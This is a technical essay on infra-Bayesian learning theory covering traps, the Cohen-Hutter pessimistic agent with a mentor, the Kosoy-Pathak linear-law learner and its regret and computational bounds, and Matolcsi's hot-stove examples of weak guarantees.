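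The designer sets part of this limit by deciding which quantities stay constant. In Kosoy's traffic example, the laws left the split between beach and cinema trips open, and equal lights guaranteed a total wait of 350 minutes. Suppose drivers actually average 500 beach trips and 100 cinema trips a day, however the lights are set. The lights that favor the beach road would then cut the total wait to 337.5 minutes. An agent whose class includes laws that fix the split can learn this, but one with only the original laws has no guarantee of doing better than 350 minutes, even after years of the same traffic.

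### Ambiguity that survives unlimited data

Economists had already studied an agent that learns some features of its world and treats others as permanently ambiguous. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) illustrates this with a series of urns, each containing five black or white balls. A coin toss at the start fixes the color of one ball, which is the same in every urn. For each urn, a new administrator who knows nothing about the earlier urns chooses the other four balls and has to include at least one of each color. The agent draws one ball from each urn.

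The chance of drawing black lies between 2/5 and 4/5 if the coin ball is black, and between 1/5 and 3/5 if it is white. Epstein and Schneider prove that when the frequency of black draws settles at a value other than one half, the agent becomes practically certain of the coin ball's color. Its beliefs about the other four balls in the next urn remain as ambiguous as at the start. If 60% of many thousands of draws are black, the agent concludes that the coin ball is black but still values a ticket paying 1 on black at only 0.4, because the next administrator may include only one black ball besides the coin ball. If all the draws came from one unchanging urn, the value would approach 0.6.

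An infra-Bayesian agent with one law for each color of the coin ball would have the same guarantee. If every draw has a 0.6 chance of being black, both laws are true, and each guarantees 0.4, one by betting on black and the other by betting on white. Adding a grid of laws that set a minimum chance of black would raise the guarantee to about 0.6. Epstein and Schneider don't make their agent learn this way because nothing in the description of the urns suggests that the past frequency will continue, and they think a Bayesian who expects it to is too confident. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need that confidence, because it can keep the wide laws and drop the narrower ones if they fail. If the administrators keep changing their habits, though, its guarantee would fall back to 0.4.

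Epstein and Schneider also apply their model to an investor who learns about stock returns. The investor thinks of the mean monthly return as the sum of a constant, which is learnable, and a changing part that is not, and that can be anything between $-\bar\lambda$ and $\bar\lambda$. After $t$ months with an average return of $\bar r$, the investor considers possible any mean within

$$\bar r \;\pm\; \left(\bar\lambda + \frac{\sigma b}{\sqrt{t}}\right).$$

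Here $\sigma$ is the monthly volatility, about 5.5% for US stocks, and $b$ depends on how readily the investor rejects explanations that fit past returns badly. With a moderate setting ($b \approx 2.15$), the shrinking term is about 1.1 percentage points after ten years and 0.4 after 79 years, while $\bar\lambda$ never shrinks. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their model takes the division between learnable and unlearnable features as given, and note that Bayesian models do the same. The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent sets this division by choosing the hypothesis class, and can hedge by including laws that draw it in different places.

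Even for the learnable part, the guarantee of vanishing regret applies to each law separately, so at any given horizon some other law in the class may still be hard to learn. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a problem where this matters. An observer must judge which of two equally likely states is true from signals of unknown reliability, anywhere from 1/2 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Under a maximin rule, the worst case is a useless signal, so the observer would ignore the data. In the paper, the observer instead minimizes regret relative to someone who knows the reliability. After one signal favoring a state, the observer gives that state a probability of 3/4, halfway between the 1/2 that a useless signal would justify and the 1 that a perfect signal would.

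If the reliability is fixed and above 1/2, this observer eventually learns the true state. But if an adversary can choose the reliability knowing that there will be $n$ signals, it can pick one that exceeds 1/2 by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The observer's regret then doesn't vanish as $n$ grows, because the observer makes a single final judgment, and the loss from getting it wrong stays the same size. In the bets on odd bits, an advantage of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per bet is just as hard to detect in $T$ bets, but the loss from missing it is only $1/\sqrt{T}$ per bet, which vanishes as $T$ grows.

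## Which classes can be learned, how fast and at what computing cost

With a grid of narrower laws, the betting agent lost very little, at most a few dozen units, before it gave up on a false one. But a designer who keeps adding laws will eventually include some that the agent can't test safely and others that it can't test in a reasonable time.

### Traps

Consider two environments in which only the first move matters. In the first, an agent that goes left receives a reward of 1 in every later round, and an agent that goes right receives 0 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a similar pair, with a Heaven and a Hell, to show that some classes aren't learnable. Suppose a policy goes left with probability $p$. As the agent's lifetime grows, its average regret approaches $1-p$ in the first environment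 and $p$ in the second. These limits add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, and the agent can't learn both environments. Each environment is also a law that leaves Murphy no choice, so an infra-Bayesian agent does no better.

The designer could replace both laws with a single wide law that allows either environment. If Murphy can't predict a coin toss, an agent that chooses by coin toss is guaranteed an average of 1/2. No policy guarantees more, so the agent's regret is zero. But it still has an even chance of ending up in Hell, and the shortfall between its average of 1/2 and the possible 1 now counts towards the class gap instead of regret.

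A trap prevents learning only if its location differs between laws in the class. If going right leads to Hell under every law, the agent goes left and has no regret. Temporary damage doesn't prevent learning either. A mistake that loses a thousand rounds of reward adds only 0.001 to the average regret over a million rounds.

Laws that refer to the agent's horizon can cause the same difficulty without any permanent harm. *Performance guarantees* describes a stove that burns the agent for half the agent's life and then turns things to gold. The agent can test this only by spending half its life touching hot stoves. If each burn is a loss of 1 and the stove never stops burning, the test leaves the agent with an average regret of 1/2. If the gold arrives after a fixed number of burns, say 1,000, the total loss from the test stays the same as the horizon grows, so its effect on average regret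 shrinks to zero. A law in a learnable class therefore can't refer to the horizon.

Infra-bandits contain no traps, because Murphy's options in each round depend only on the current action. For laws with hidden states, Kosoy proved that a class is learnable if every law in it has finitely many states and these states communicate. States communicate if, for any two of them, the agent has a policy that takes it from one to the other with probability 1, whatever the law allows Murphy to do.

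The tiger law fails this condition because no policy brings back an extinct population. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by treating such a task as one episode among many. Appel and Kosoy analyze sequential problems this way: each round is a whole episode, the agent's action is its policy for that episode, and nothing carries over to the next. An organization that managed hundreds of separate tiger populations, one after another, could then learn from its early losses, but this doesn't help a group that looks after the last population.

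Infra-Bayesianism is meant to handle environments that the agent can't describe exactly, so Kosoy has called it orthogonal, to a first approximation, to the problem of traps. *Performance guarantees* also treats traps as a separate open problem, one that seriously limits both classical and infra-Bayesian theory because the real world is full of them. The fatal stroke in the original complaint about pessimism is an example of a trap.

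### Pessimism as a defense against traps

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses worst-case reasoning to avoid traps. The agent holds a collection of world-models, each a complete description of the environment, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It takes the models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected return among them. If four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, the agent considers the first three when $\beta = 0.95$ and all four when $\beta = 0.98$.

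Such an agent avoids anything unfamiliar, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that the designer knows to be safe. Before each move, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. The mentor chooses the move if that value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

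Suppose the agent gives even odds to the two environments with a Heaven and a Hell. Either first move could lead to permanent loss, so the agent's worst-case value is zero and the mentor moves first. If the mentor knows the way to Heaven, the agent gets there too and can then tell from its rewards which environment it is in.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, with a suitable collection of models, the designer can choose $\beta$ so that the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, such as a particular disaster. The designer doesn't need to know how to describe the disaster formally.

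All of this assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the world-models and the mentor's real policy is among the models of the mentor. The collection can be broad enough to make this a mild assumption, but then the agent's beliefs become intractable to compute. Realizability also lets the agent's pessimism fade. As data accumulate, the most probable models come to match the true environment on the results of the agent's policy, so the worst of them is only slightly worse than the true environment. Within an infra-Bayesian law, by contrast, the credal set stays as wide as the designer made it. Kosoy has suggested that the two approaches might be compatible, since both use the maximin rule.

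### Learning a linear law

Kosoy and Pathak work out how fast an agent can learn when no mistake is permanent and the laws consist of linear equations on average outcomes. They consider both the agent's regret and its computing time.

A small example shows how their agent learns. It picks a level of precaution $x$ between 0 and 1. The outcome is a pair of numbers $(y_1, y_2)$ inside a disk of radius 1, and the reward is $y_2 - 0.2x$, so full precaution lowers the reward by 0.2. The true law requires $y_1$ to average $0.8x$ and doesn't constrain $y_2$ any further. Without precaution, Murphy can push the average of $y_2$ down to $-1$, for a worst-case reward of $-1$. With full precaution, $y_1$ averages 0.8, so Murphy can push the average of $y_2$ down only to $-0.6$, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The worst-case reward is then $-0.8$, so an agent that knew the law would take full precaution.

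Our agent knows the disk and the reward but not the law. It writes each action and average outcome as a list, $w = (1, x, y_1, y_2)$. A law made of linear equations confines these lists to a flat space through the origin. Without noise, the agent could keep the smallest such space that contains every list it has seen.

Suppose the agent tries both extremes and $y_2$ is 0 each time, so it sees $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0.8, 0)$. These two lists span a plane in which every action has exactly one possible outcome, $(0.8x, 0)$. The agent infers that it earns 0 without precaution and $-0.2$ with it, so it stops taking precautions. As long as Murphy leaves $y_2$ at 0, the agent never learns that $y_2$ can change, but it loses nothing, since it earns 0.8 a round more than the true law guarantees.

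If $y_2$ later drops to $-1$, the agent sees $(1, 0, 0, -1)$, which lies outside the plane. Adding this list to the space makes every value of $y_2$ inside the disk possible after every action. The agent now calculates the same worst cases as someone who knew the law and switches to full precaution. It lost 0.2 in each round that its mistake lasted. The true law's space has only three dimensions, so the agent can't see another list outside its own space.

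The agent is optimistic about which law holds, because it acts on the tightest one that fits its observations, but pessimistic within that law. It earns at least what the law guarantees as long as the law keeps fitting. If the law stops fitting, the agent learns a new direction in which outcomes can vary.

This process can't reverse, because the space never shrinks. If $y_2$ went back to 0 and stayed there, the agent would keep taking full precaution and giving up 0.2 a round. Its regret would be no worse, because the best true law in the class still guarantees only $-0.8$. A linear equation that must hold in every round can't express that $y_2$ rarely falls.

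### The algorithm with noisy outcomes

Real observations scatter around their averages, so a single outcome can't show a new direction with certainty. Kosoy and Pathak replace the flat space with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, which a matrix $V$ describes:

$$E_V = \{\,w : w^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} w \le 1\,\}.$$

Their warm-up algorithm first rescales the actions and outcomes so that each fills a ball of radius 1. It then repeats four steps:

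1. For each action $x$, it treats an average outcome $y$ as possible if $(1, x, y)$ lies inside the ellipsoid. At the start, the ellipsoid is a tiny ball of radius $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the length of a block of rounds.
2. If some action has no possible outcomes yet, the agent chooses that action. Otherwise it chooses the action with the highest worst-case reward over its possible outcomes.
3. It plays this action for $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes to get $\bar y$.
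4. If $\bar w = (1, x, \bar y)$ lies inside the ellipsoid, nothing changes. If it lies outside, the agent replaces $V$ with $V + \bar w \bar w^{\mathsf T}$, which stretches the ellipsoid far enough to contain $\bar w$.

Averaging over a block reduces the noise to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with high probability the ellipsoid never extends much further than that from the true law's space. Each update multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by more than $\sqrt{2}$. Since outcomes are bounded, the ellipsoid can't keep growing at this rate, so the number of updates is at most proportional to $\log n$.

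Blocks without an update go well for the agent. Let $H(x)$ be the worst-case reward of action $x$ over the outcomes that the agent treats as possible, and let $x^*$ be the best action under the true law. Then, for some constant $c$ and up to logarithmic factors,

$$r(x,\bar y) \;\ge\; H(x) \;\ge\; H(x^*) \;\ge\; V_h - \frac{c}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because the observed average was among the possible outcomes, and the second because the agent chose the action with the highest score. The third holds because everything the agent treats as possible is close to something the true law allows. Over $T$ rounds, the blocks without an update add at most about $T/\sqrt{n}$ to regret, and the few blocks with an update can each add up to about $n$. Setting $n$ to about $T^{2/3}$ balances the two amounts and gives total regret of about $T^{2/3}$.

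### Reaching the fastest possible rate

The warm-up algorithm wastes rounds because it finishes every block, even when the first few outcomes are already far from what it expected. The full learner of Kosoy and Pathak can stop early. It scores each action by

$$U(x) = \min_{y}\left[\,r(x,y) + \lambda\, w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w\,\right], \qquad w = (1,x,y).$$

The penalty, with weight $\lambda$, is small for outcomes like those the agent has seen and large for unfamiliar ones. Murphy can therefore use any outcome in the calculation, but unfamiliar ones count for less. The agent plays the action with the highest score and updates its running average after every round. It ends the block when the number of rounds in it multiplied by $\bar w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}\bar w$ reaches 1, so the block lasts two rounds if $\bar w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}\bar w$ is 0.5 and a thousand if it is 0.001.

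Each of the roughly $\log T$ blocks adds at most about $\lambda$ to regret, and every round adds about $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ close to $\sqrt{T}$, the total is about $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

No algorithm can do much better, because the class includes the stochastic linear bandit problem, in which the average reward is an unknown linear function of the action. Every learner has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times $\sqrt{T}$ on that problem, and so also on the larger class.

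These rates leave out constants, which are large in the proofs. Suppose the action and the outcome are each a single number, and the reward is the outcome, which lies between $-1$ and 1. With the constants from the proof for the full learner, the bound on average regret is about 2.2 after 10 billion rounds, which is more than the reward's whole range of 2, and about 0.3 after a trillion. Worst-case proofs usually overstate regret, so the agent may learn far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

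### Laws that graze the edge

The bounds also depend on a number $S$ between 0 and 1, which measures how far a law stays from tangency. Write $D$ for the ball of outcomes and $K(x)$ for the part of it that satisfies the law's equations after action $x$. The condition is that every solution $p$ of the equations outside the ball satisfies

$$\operatorname{dist}(p, D) \;\ge\; S\,\operatorname{dist}(p, K(x)).$$

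If the outcomes form a disk of radius 1 and the solutions form a line at a distance $a$ from the center, $S$ is $\sqrt{1-a^2}$, which is 1 when the line passes through the center. In the precaution example the line moves out to a distance of 0.8, so $S$ is 0.6.

Near-tangent laws are hard to learn because a tiny error in the law makes a large difference to the worst case. At full precaution, the law fixed $y_1$ at 0.8 and allowed $y_2$ to fall to $-0.6$. If the average of $y_1$ were 0.79 instead, $y_2$ could fall to about $-0.61$. But if a law fixes $y_1$ at 1, the only point of the disk that satisfies it is $(1,0)$, so $y_2$ must be 0. If $y_1$ actually averages 0.99, $y_2$ can fall to about $-0.14$. Distinguishing 0.99 from 1 amid ordinary noise takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, and the agent could lose 0.14 in each.

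The main part of the full learner's bound grows with $(1+1/S)^2$, which is about 7 for $S=0.6$ and 121 for $S=0.1$. The agent doesn't need to know $S$, but a designer who writes laws close to the limits of what can happen should expect slower learning.

### What a larger class costs in data

With few actions and no memory, adding laws to the hypothesis class need not worsen the regret bound. An algorithm for adversarial bandits, where rewards can change at every step, has regret of about $\sqrt{kT}$ over $T$ steps under every infra-bandit with $k$ actions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

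With thousands of actions, the agent has to use what it learns from one action to predict the results of others, and regret then depends on the class. Kosoy and Appel and Kosoy study linear laws in which $Z$ is the number of dimensions needed to specify a law and $W$ is the dimension of the space of constraints. Their bounds also include $S$ and a number $R$, which generalizes the condition number, a standard measure of how strongly a linear problem magnifies errors. Logarithmic factors aside, the bounds are:

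| Source | Regret over $T$ rounds |
|---|---|
| Kosoy | $Z^2\left(1+\tfrac1S\right)R\sqrt{WT}$ |
| Appel and Kosoy | $Z\left(1+\tfrac1S\right)R\sqrt{WT}$ |

Neither bound depends on the number of actions or outcomes. If the designer doubles $Z$ and changes nothing else, the agent needs 16 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret under the older bound, and four times as many under the newer one. Kosoy also proves lower bounds for special cases, which show that some dependence on the dimension, $S$ and $R$ is unavoidable.

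For a finite class $H$ of laws, Appel and Kosoy separate the difficulty of estimating outcomes from the difficulty of making decisions. Their estimator works like a prediction market in which each law has a bettor who bets against the market's forecasts. The market sets its odds so that total wealth never changes. If a law is true, its bettor profits, on average, whenever the forecasts stray from what that law allows. Since no bettor can hold more than the total wealth, one who starts with a share of $1/(2|H|)$ can multiply it by at most $2|H|$, so the forecasts' total error is at most about $\ln(2|H|)$. Going from a thousand laws to a million less than doubles this bound.

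The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecast reward is too high. Suppose a true law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an action that yields 0.8, while the market keeps forecasting 0.9. That forecast is consistent with the law, so the law's bettor gains nothing from it, but the pessimistic bettor profits by betting against it and so pulls it down.

Good forecasts alone don't ensure low regret. Suppose there are a million passwords and a million laws, and under each law a different password gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. The logarithm of the number of laws is only about 14, but an agent that can try one password per round will need about half a million tries on average. Appel and Kosoy measure the difficulty of this kind of search with a decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it is the regret an agent must accept in a round while the laws it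 needs to tell apart still produce nearly the same outcomes. They show that if this coefficient shrinks too slowly as the outcomes become more alike, no algorithm can keep regret below a fixed power of $T$ with exponent less than 1.

That standard is stricter than the earlier definition of a learnable class because it requires one rate for all the laws. If the correct password is somewhere on an infinite numbered list, an agent that tries the passwords in order eventually finds it, so its average regret goes to zero under every law. But after $T$ rounds, the agent still hasn't found the password if it is number $T+1$. The class is therefore learnable by the earlier definition, but no single horizon is long enough for all its laws.

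For sequential problems with visible states, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound of about

$$\ell\sqrt{s^3 a\,T},$$

where $T$ is the number of episodes, $\ell$ the number of steps in each, $s$ the number of states and $a$ the number of actions. The best previous bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. The new one is still demanding. With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, it guarantees nothing until about half a million episodes have passed, even if we ignore constants and logarithms. A designer who adds states to make a law more informative pays for them with the cube of their number under the square root.

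### What a larger class costs in computing

The estimators and decision rules of Appel and Kosoy are not guaranteed to run in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak call a learner computationally efficient if its running time is polynomial in $T$ and in the length of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that length times $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. The regret bound matters because, if average regret only had to vanish eventually, an exponential-time algorithm could qualify by waiting for exponentially many rounds before doing anything useful. Its running time would then be polynomial in $T$.

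Their learner meets this standard because the shapes it uses are round. To choose an action, the agent must maximize a minimum, which is often intractable. Here duality, a standard technique, turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving a single optimization problem with at most nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the actions and outcomes have. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed. A ball adds only one quadratic constraint, whereas a shape with flat faces adds a constraint for each face.

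Changing the shapes or the equations slightly makes the problem NP-hard. No efficient learner can then handle every problem in the family unless efficient algorithms also exist for thousands of famous problems that appear to have none. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three changes:

| Change | Example or consequence |
|---|---|
| Outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball | A simplex is the natural shape for a list of probabilities that add up to 1 |
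| Actions fill a polytope instead of a ball | A cube, where each of many settings can range from $-1$ to 1 |
| The coefficients of the outcomes may depend on the action | Different actions can leave Murphy free in different directions |

The first two proofs use the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. When the outcomes form a simplex, the worst-case reward of an action can be a sum of absolute values. To maximize this sum, the agent must in effect choose a plus or minus sign for each term, and each pattern of signs corresponds to a way of dividing the network. A network of 50 points has more than a thousand trillion patterns.

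The third change matters most for designing careful agents, which need laws that leave Murphy fewer options after some actions than after others. In the tractable class, Murphy can move in the same directions after every action, and only the curved edge of the ball makes some actions safer, as in the precaution example. A designer who wants an action to rule out one particular danger would naturally let the equations change with the action, but Kosoy and Pathak show that this is enough to make the general problem hard. Individual problems of this type may still be easy, and a class with few actions avoids the difficulty.

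In all three cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true law. An efficient learner would give an efficient way to find that action, since a designer could run it against a simulated Murphy and see which actions the learner settles on. But an efficient way to find the best action under a known law doesn't always give an efficient learner, as a last construction shows. The agent chooses $k$ points out of $n$ on each turn, and each law has its own hidden set of $k$ points. After every action, the agent sees a network on all $n$ points, and the law requires every two points in its hidden set to be linked. The reward is the share of pairs in the agent's chosen set that are linked. An agent that knows the hidden set can choose it and be certain of a reward of 1.

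Now suppose Murphy shows the same network every round. The agent sees the whole network after its first move, so it needs no more data. To earn the full reward, it must find $k$ points that are all linked to one another. This is the clique problem, another standard NP-hard task. With 40 points and a hidden set of 10, there are about 848 million sets to check, and that number grows exponentially if both sizes increase in proportion.

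## What happens when no informative hypothesis is true

A class can be learnable and require little computation, yet contain no informative law that is true in the agent's environment. The best true law is then the empty law or something close to it, which guarantees very little. David Matolcsi studied this case in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) and concluded that infra-Bayesian agents have better guarantees in general environments than classical ones, but that the guarantees are still "pretty weak".

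### A foolish policy with low regret

In Matolcsi's main example, the agent sees a bit in every round and takes a loss of 10 whenever the bit is 1. It also chooses between an action that adds no loss and one that adds a loss of 1. Matolcsi later tells a story about a hot stove with the same structure, so we can call the first action "leave" and the second "touch". The bits follow a fixed sequence that the agent can't influence, so touching only adds to its loss.

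Suppose the class consists of infra-bandits, which have no memory, and the bits strictly alternate between 0 and 1. One policy touches the stove as long as the bits alternate, except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. If the pattern ever breaks, the agent switches permanently to the sensible policy that learns infra-bandits. Because the pattern never breaks, the agent indefinitely loses about 6 a round instead of 5.

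This policy nevertheless has vanishing average regret under every infra-bandit law. Each law limits the chance of a 1 after each action, and the limit is the same in every round. Suppose the chance of a 1 after touching is at most 0.9. An alternating sequence needs a 1 in every second round, so the probability that it lasts for 100 touches is at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. The pattern soon breaks, and the agent loses only a small, fixed amount before it starts acting sensibly. The pattern also breaks, though more slowly, if the law limits the 1s only after leaving. (Matolcsi's simpler version never leaves the stove alone while the pattern lasts, so it would have high regret under such a law.) If the law allows a certain 1 after either action, Murphy can keep the pattern going, but this agent then loses only 6 a round, whereas any agent would lose 10 a round if he sent only 1s.

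In the alternating world, a true infra-bandit law has to allow both 0 with certainty and 1 with certainty. It therefore guarantees a loss of at most 10 a round, a bound the foolish agent easily meets.

The failure doesn't depend on one exact sequence, because the policy could tolerate up to $\sqrt{n}$ repeated bits among the first $n$. That is 100 in 10,000, whereas fair coin flips would produce about 5,000. Matolcsi finds the example somewhat contrived, since there is no obvious reason for an agent to have this flaw. But it shows that low regret within a class doesn't ensure sensible behavior outside it.

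### The square-free sequence

If the designer adds laws with finitely many hidden states, one of them describes the alternating sequence exactly, and no policy with low regret can keep touching the stove when the bits follow that sequence. Matolcsi therefore uses the earlier sequence that has 1s at the square-free positions, which no finite-state law fully describes. The foolish policy now touches the stove for as long as the bits match this sequence.

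A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are complete finite-state descriptions can have low regret despite this flaw, because under each hypothesis the sequence almost certainly breaks off early. A partial law can rule the flaw out for an infra-Bayesian agent. Suppose the class includes the law "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the other bits are free". This law fixes a third of the bits. If the agent never touches the stove, Murphy does the most harm by making all the other bits 1, and the agent loses $10 \times \tfrac23 \approx 6.67$ a round.

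Murphy can inflict more loss on the foolish agent by sending the square-free sequence, which the law allows. About 60.8% of its bits are 1. These add an average loss of 6.08 a round, and touching the stove adds 1, for a total of 7.08. That is 0.41 more than the loss the law guarantees, and the difference never shrinks. The foolish policy therefore has high regret under this law, and no agent that learns the class can follow it.

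The law doesn't rule out all touching, however. The square-free sequence costs 6.08 a round, so an agent can add up to 0.59 a round in burns before it exceeds 6.67. More detailed laws leave less room:

| Positions fixed at 0 | Guaranteed limit on average loss | Share of rounds in which a low-regret agent may touch |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 7.50 | All |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 6.67 | 59% |
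| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 6.40 | 32% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 6.27 | 19% |

How detailed the law must be depends on the size of the agent's other possible losses. If each 1 meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, even the last law in the table would allow the agent to touch the stove in every round. To rule that out with constraints of this kind, the law would have to cover the squares of the first seven primes, from 4 to 289. A law for 4 and 9 only requires tracking a position in a cycle of 36, but the cycle for all seven squares has about 261 billion positions.

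In a follow-up post, *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, Matolcsi describes a similar gap in a guessing game. The agent guesses each bit of the square-free sequence, and its hypothesis class includes the law that every fourth bit is 0. This law leaves the other bits unconstrained, so if Murphy can make every guess about them wrong, it guarantees only that a quarter of the guesses are right. An agent that always guesses 1 meets the guarantee, since it is right about 61% of the time, but it gets every fourth bit wrong. Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns to guess the fourth bits correctly. Kosoy replied that agents shouldn't always guess those bits correctly, because a wrong guess might make other bits easier to guess. In her view, particular actions matter only as a means to the agent's overall success.

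### Promises in Morse code

Requiring the best policy for a given prior, instead of any policy with low regret, doesn't always prevent such flaws, as Matolcsi's next example shows. The agent finds that touching the stove has no effect on the bits. Then it notices a Morse code message in the bits, promising that if it touches the stove until round 1,000, the next 1,000 bits will all be 0. The agent complies, but the promised bits don't come. A new message contains an apology and the same promise for round 10,000.

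The agent may fall for this repeatedly if its prior favors laws that force Murphy to send such messages and keep his word. Under most other laws, Murphy would have no reason to send them, because if he had enough control over the bits to write messages, he would send more 1s instead. The agent can therefore waste a substantial part of its life, even though the class is learnable and none of its laws contains a trap.

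The prior in this example is contrived, and a prior that favors simple laws might avoid the problem, but it might also help a Bayesian. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that gives weight to every computable sequence, with more for simpler ones. If every even-numbered bit is 0, a normalized version of the method comes to predict those bits with practical certainty, even when no computer can produce the pattern of the odd-numbered bits. Matolcsi described the case in which even-numbered bits are 0 only 80% of the time as an open question. So a Bayesian with a very rich prior can sometimes learn part of a world it can't describe, though such a prior takes far too much computation to use.

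### The hot stove

People don't need a complete theory of the world to learn that a hot stove burns, and infra-Bayesian laws were supposed to give agents the same ability. In Matolcsi's story, an agent has learned this from many burns. One day it rains and the agent stubs its toe, which is what it expects from a world that Murphy controls. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, so it keeps its hands away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together outweigh the harm of a burn, so they can't just be a trick. None of the agent's laws explains them, and it has no plan for a world this kind, so it decides that it "might as well celebrate by touching the hot stove".

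The regret bound allows the agent to touch the stove often. Suppose that under the agent's only informative law, each touch adds 1 to the loss and everything else adds between 0 and 10 a round. The law guarantees an average loss of at most 10 if the agent never touches the stove. If everything else in fact adds 9.7 a round, the agent can touch the stove in 30% of rounds and still keep its average loss to 10. If everything else adds 5, the agent can touch the stove in every round and its average loss will be 6, which is 4 below the guaranteed maximum.

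Murphy would never give the agent a long run of good luck to trick it into a burn. The burn would add 1 to the agent's loss, but Murphy would have to give up 5 in other losses to cause it. The agent's behavior after such a run therefore doesn't affect its worst case, so a bound on the worst case doesn't limit that behavior.

Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because the trouble arises only if enough good luck remains unexplained. If some law explains nearly all of it, the remaining luck is worth less than avoiding a burn, and the agent again has a reason to treat that luck as a trick.

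### Capping the average harm

One proposed repair is to add laws under which the stove always burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most $c$ a round, with many different values of $c$. If everything else causes an average loss of 5 a round, the law with $c = 5$ is true. That law guarantees an average loss of at most 5, so the agent can get burned in only a vanishing share of rounds. Matolcsi calls this the best idea for a simple class that would solve the problem, but thinks it fails because the designer has to choose a period over which to average.

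With a fixed period, the law might allow at most 50 bad bits in every 100 rounds. This works if bad luck is spread evenly, but if the number of bad bits varies from 45 to 55 with an average of 50, the cap has to be 55 to be true. The guarantee is then 5.5, and the agent may touch the stove in half of all rounds. Matolcsi's main objection concerns runs of good and bad luck that keep getting longer. If each run is twice as long as the last, some run of bad luck eventually fills any fixed period, so every useful cap of this kind is false and only the guarantee of 10 remains. Over a long life, an agent that never touches the stove would lose at most about 6.7 a round, and one that always touches it at most about 7.7.

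Appel and Kosoy later used surrogate laws, which set a lower bound on the results of one recommended action. These laws are more flexible because they can permit a poor reward now if the agent reaches a better state. But the bound has to hold in every episode, and bad luck that lasts a whole episode can violate it.

If the law averages over the agent's whole life instead, it depends on the agent's horizon. Matolcsi rejects such laws because they undermine learnability, as shown by the example of the stove that turned things to gold after half a lifetime. That example doesn't show that the caps themselves are unlearnable. If the stove burns and does no good under every law in the class, and the laws differ only in their caps, an agent that never touches the stove has no regret under any of them. The difficulty returns when the class also includes laws under which enough touching brings a reward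 late in life, because the agent can't test those laws without risking a large loss.

Matolcsi saw no third way to write the law, but one candidate is a cap on the running average, such as "after the first 100 rounds, the average loss so far from everything else is never more than 7 a round". This cap doesn't refer to the horizon and stays true when the runs of luck keep doubling, but it helps only with some horizons. If the agent's life ends after a long bad run, the average loss from everything else is about 6.7, and the agent can touch the stove in at most a third of rounds. If it ends after a long good run, the average is about 3.3, and the agent can touch the stove every time. The law's state must also include a running total that can grow without limit, so the learnability theorem for finite-state laws doesn't cover it.

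### Exploration and natural algorithms

Kosoy answered the stove story in the comments on Matolcsi's post. She first said that the agent is exploring when it touches the stove, not celebrating. It is testing hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good, and she said no agent can learn without doing this. She argued that exploration looks stupid in the stove example, but that people who played with chemicals before there was a science of chemistry looked stupid too, and their work led to fertilizers, medicines and plastics.

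Matolcsi replied that when the story begins, the agent has already explored and burned its hand many times, and it is strange that a change in the weather removes the guarantee that it will stop. The numbers support this reply. An agent that explores in rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on touches the stove 1,000 times in a million rounds, which adds only 0.001 to its average loss. When the agent loses 5 a round from the rest of life, the regret bound permits a million touches, far more than exploration can explain.

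Kosoy then conceded that a regret bound doesn't by itself rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't do it. She meant algorithms that pick a hypothesis that seems plausible given the data and follow its best policy for a while. An agent using such an algorithm touches the stove only if doing so is worthwhile under some plausible hypothesis.

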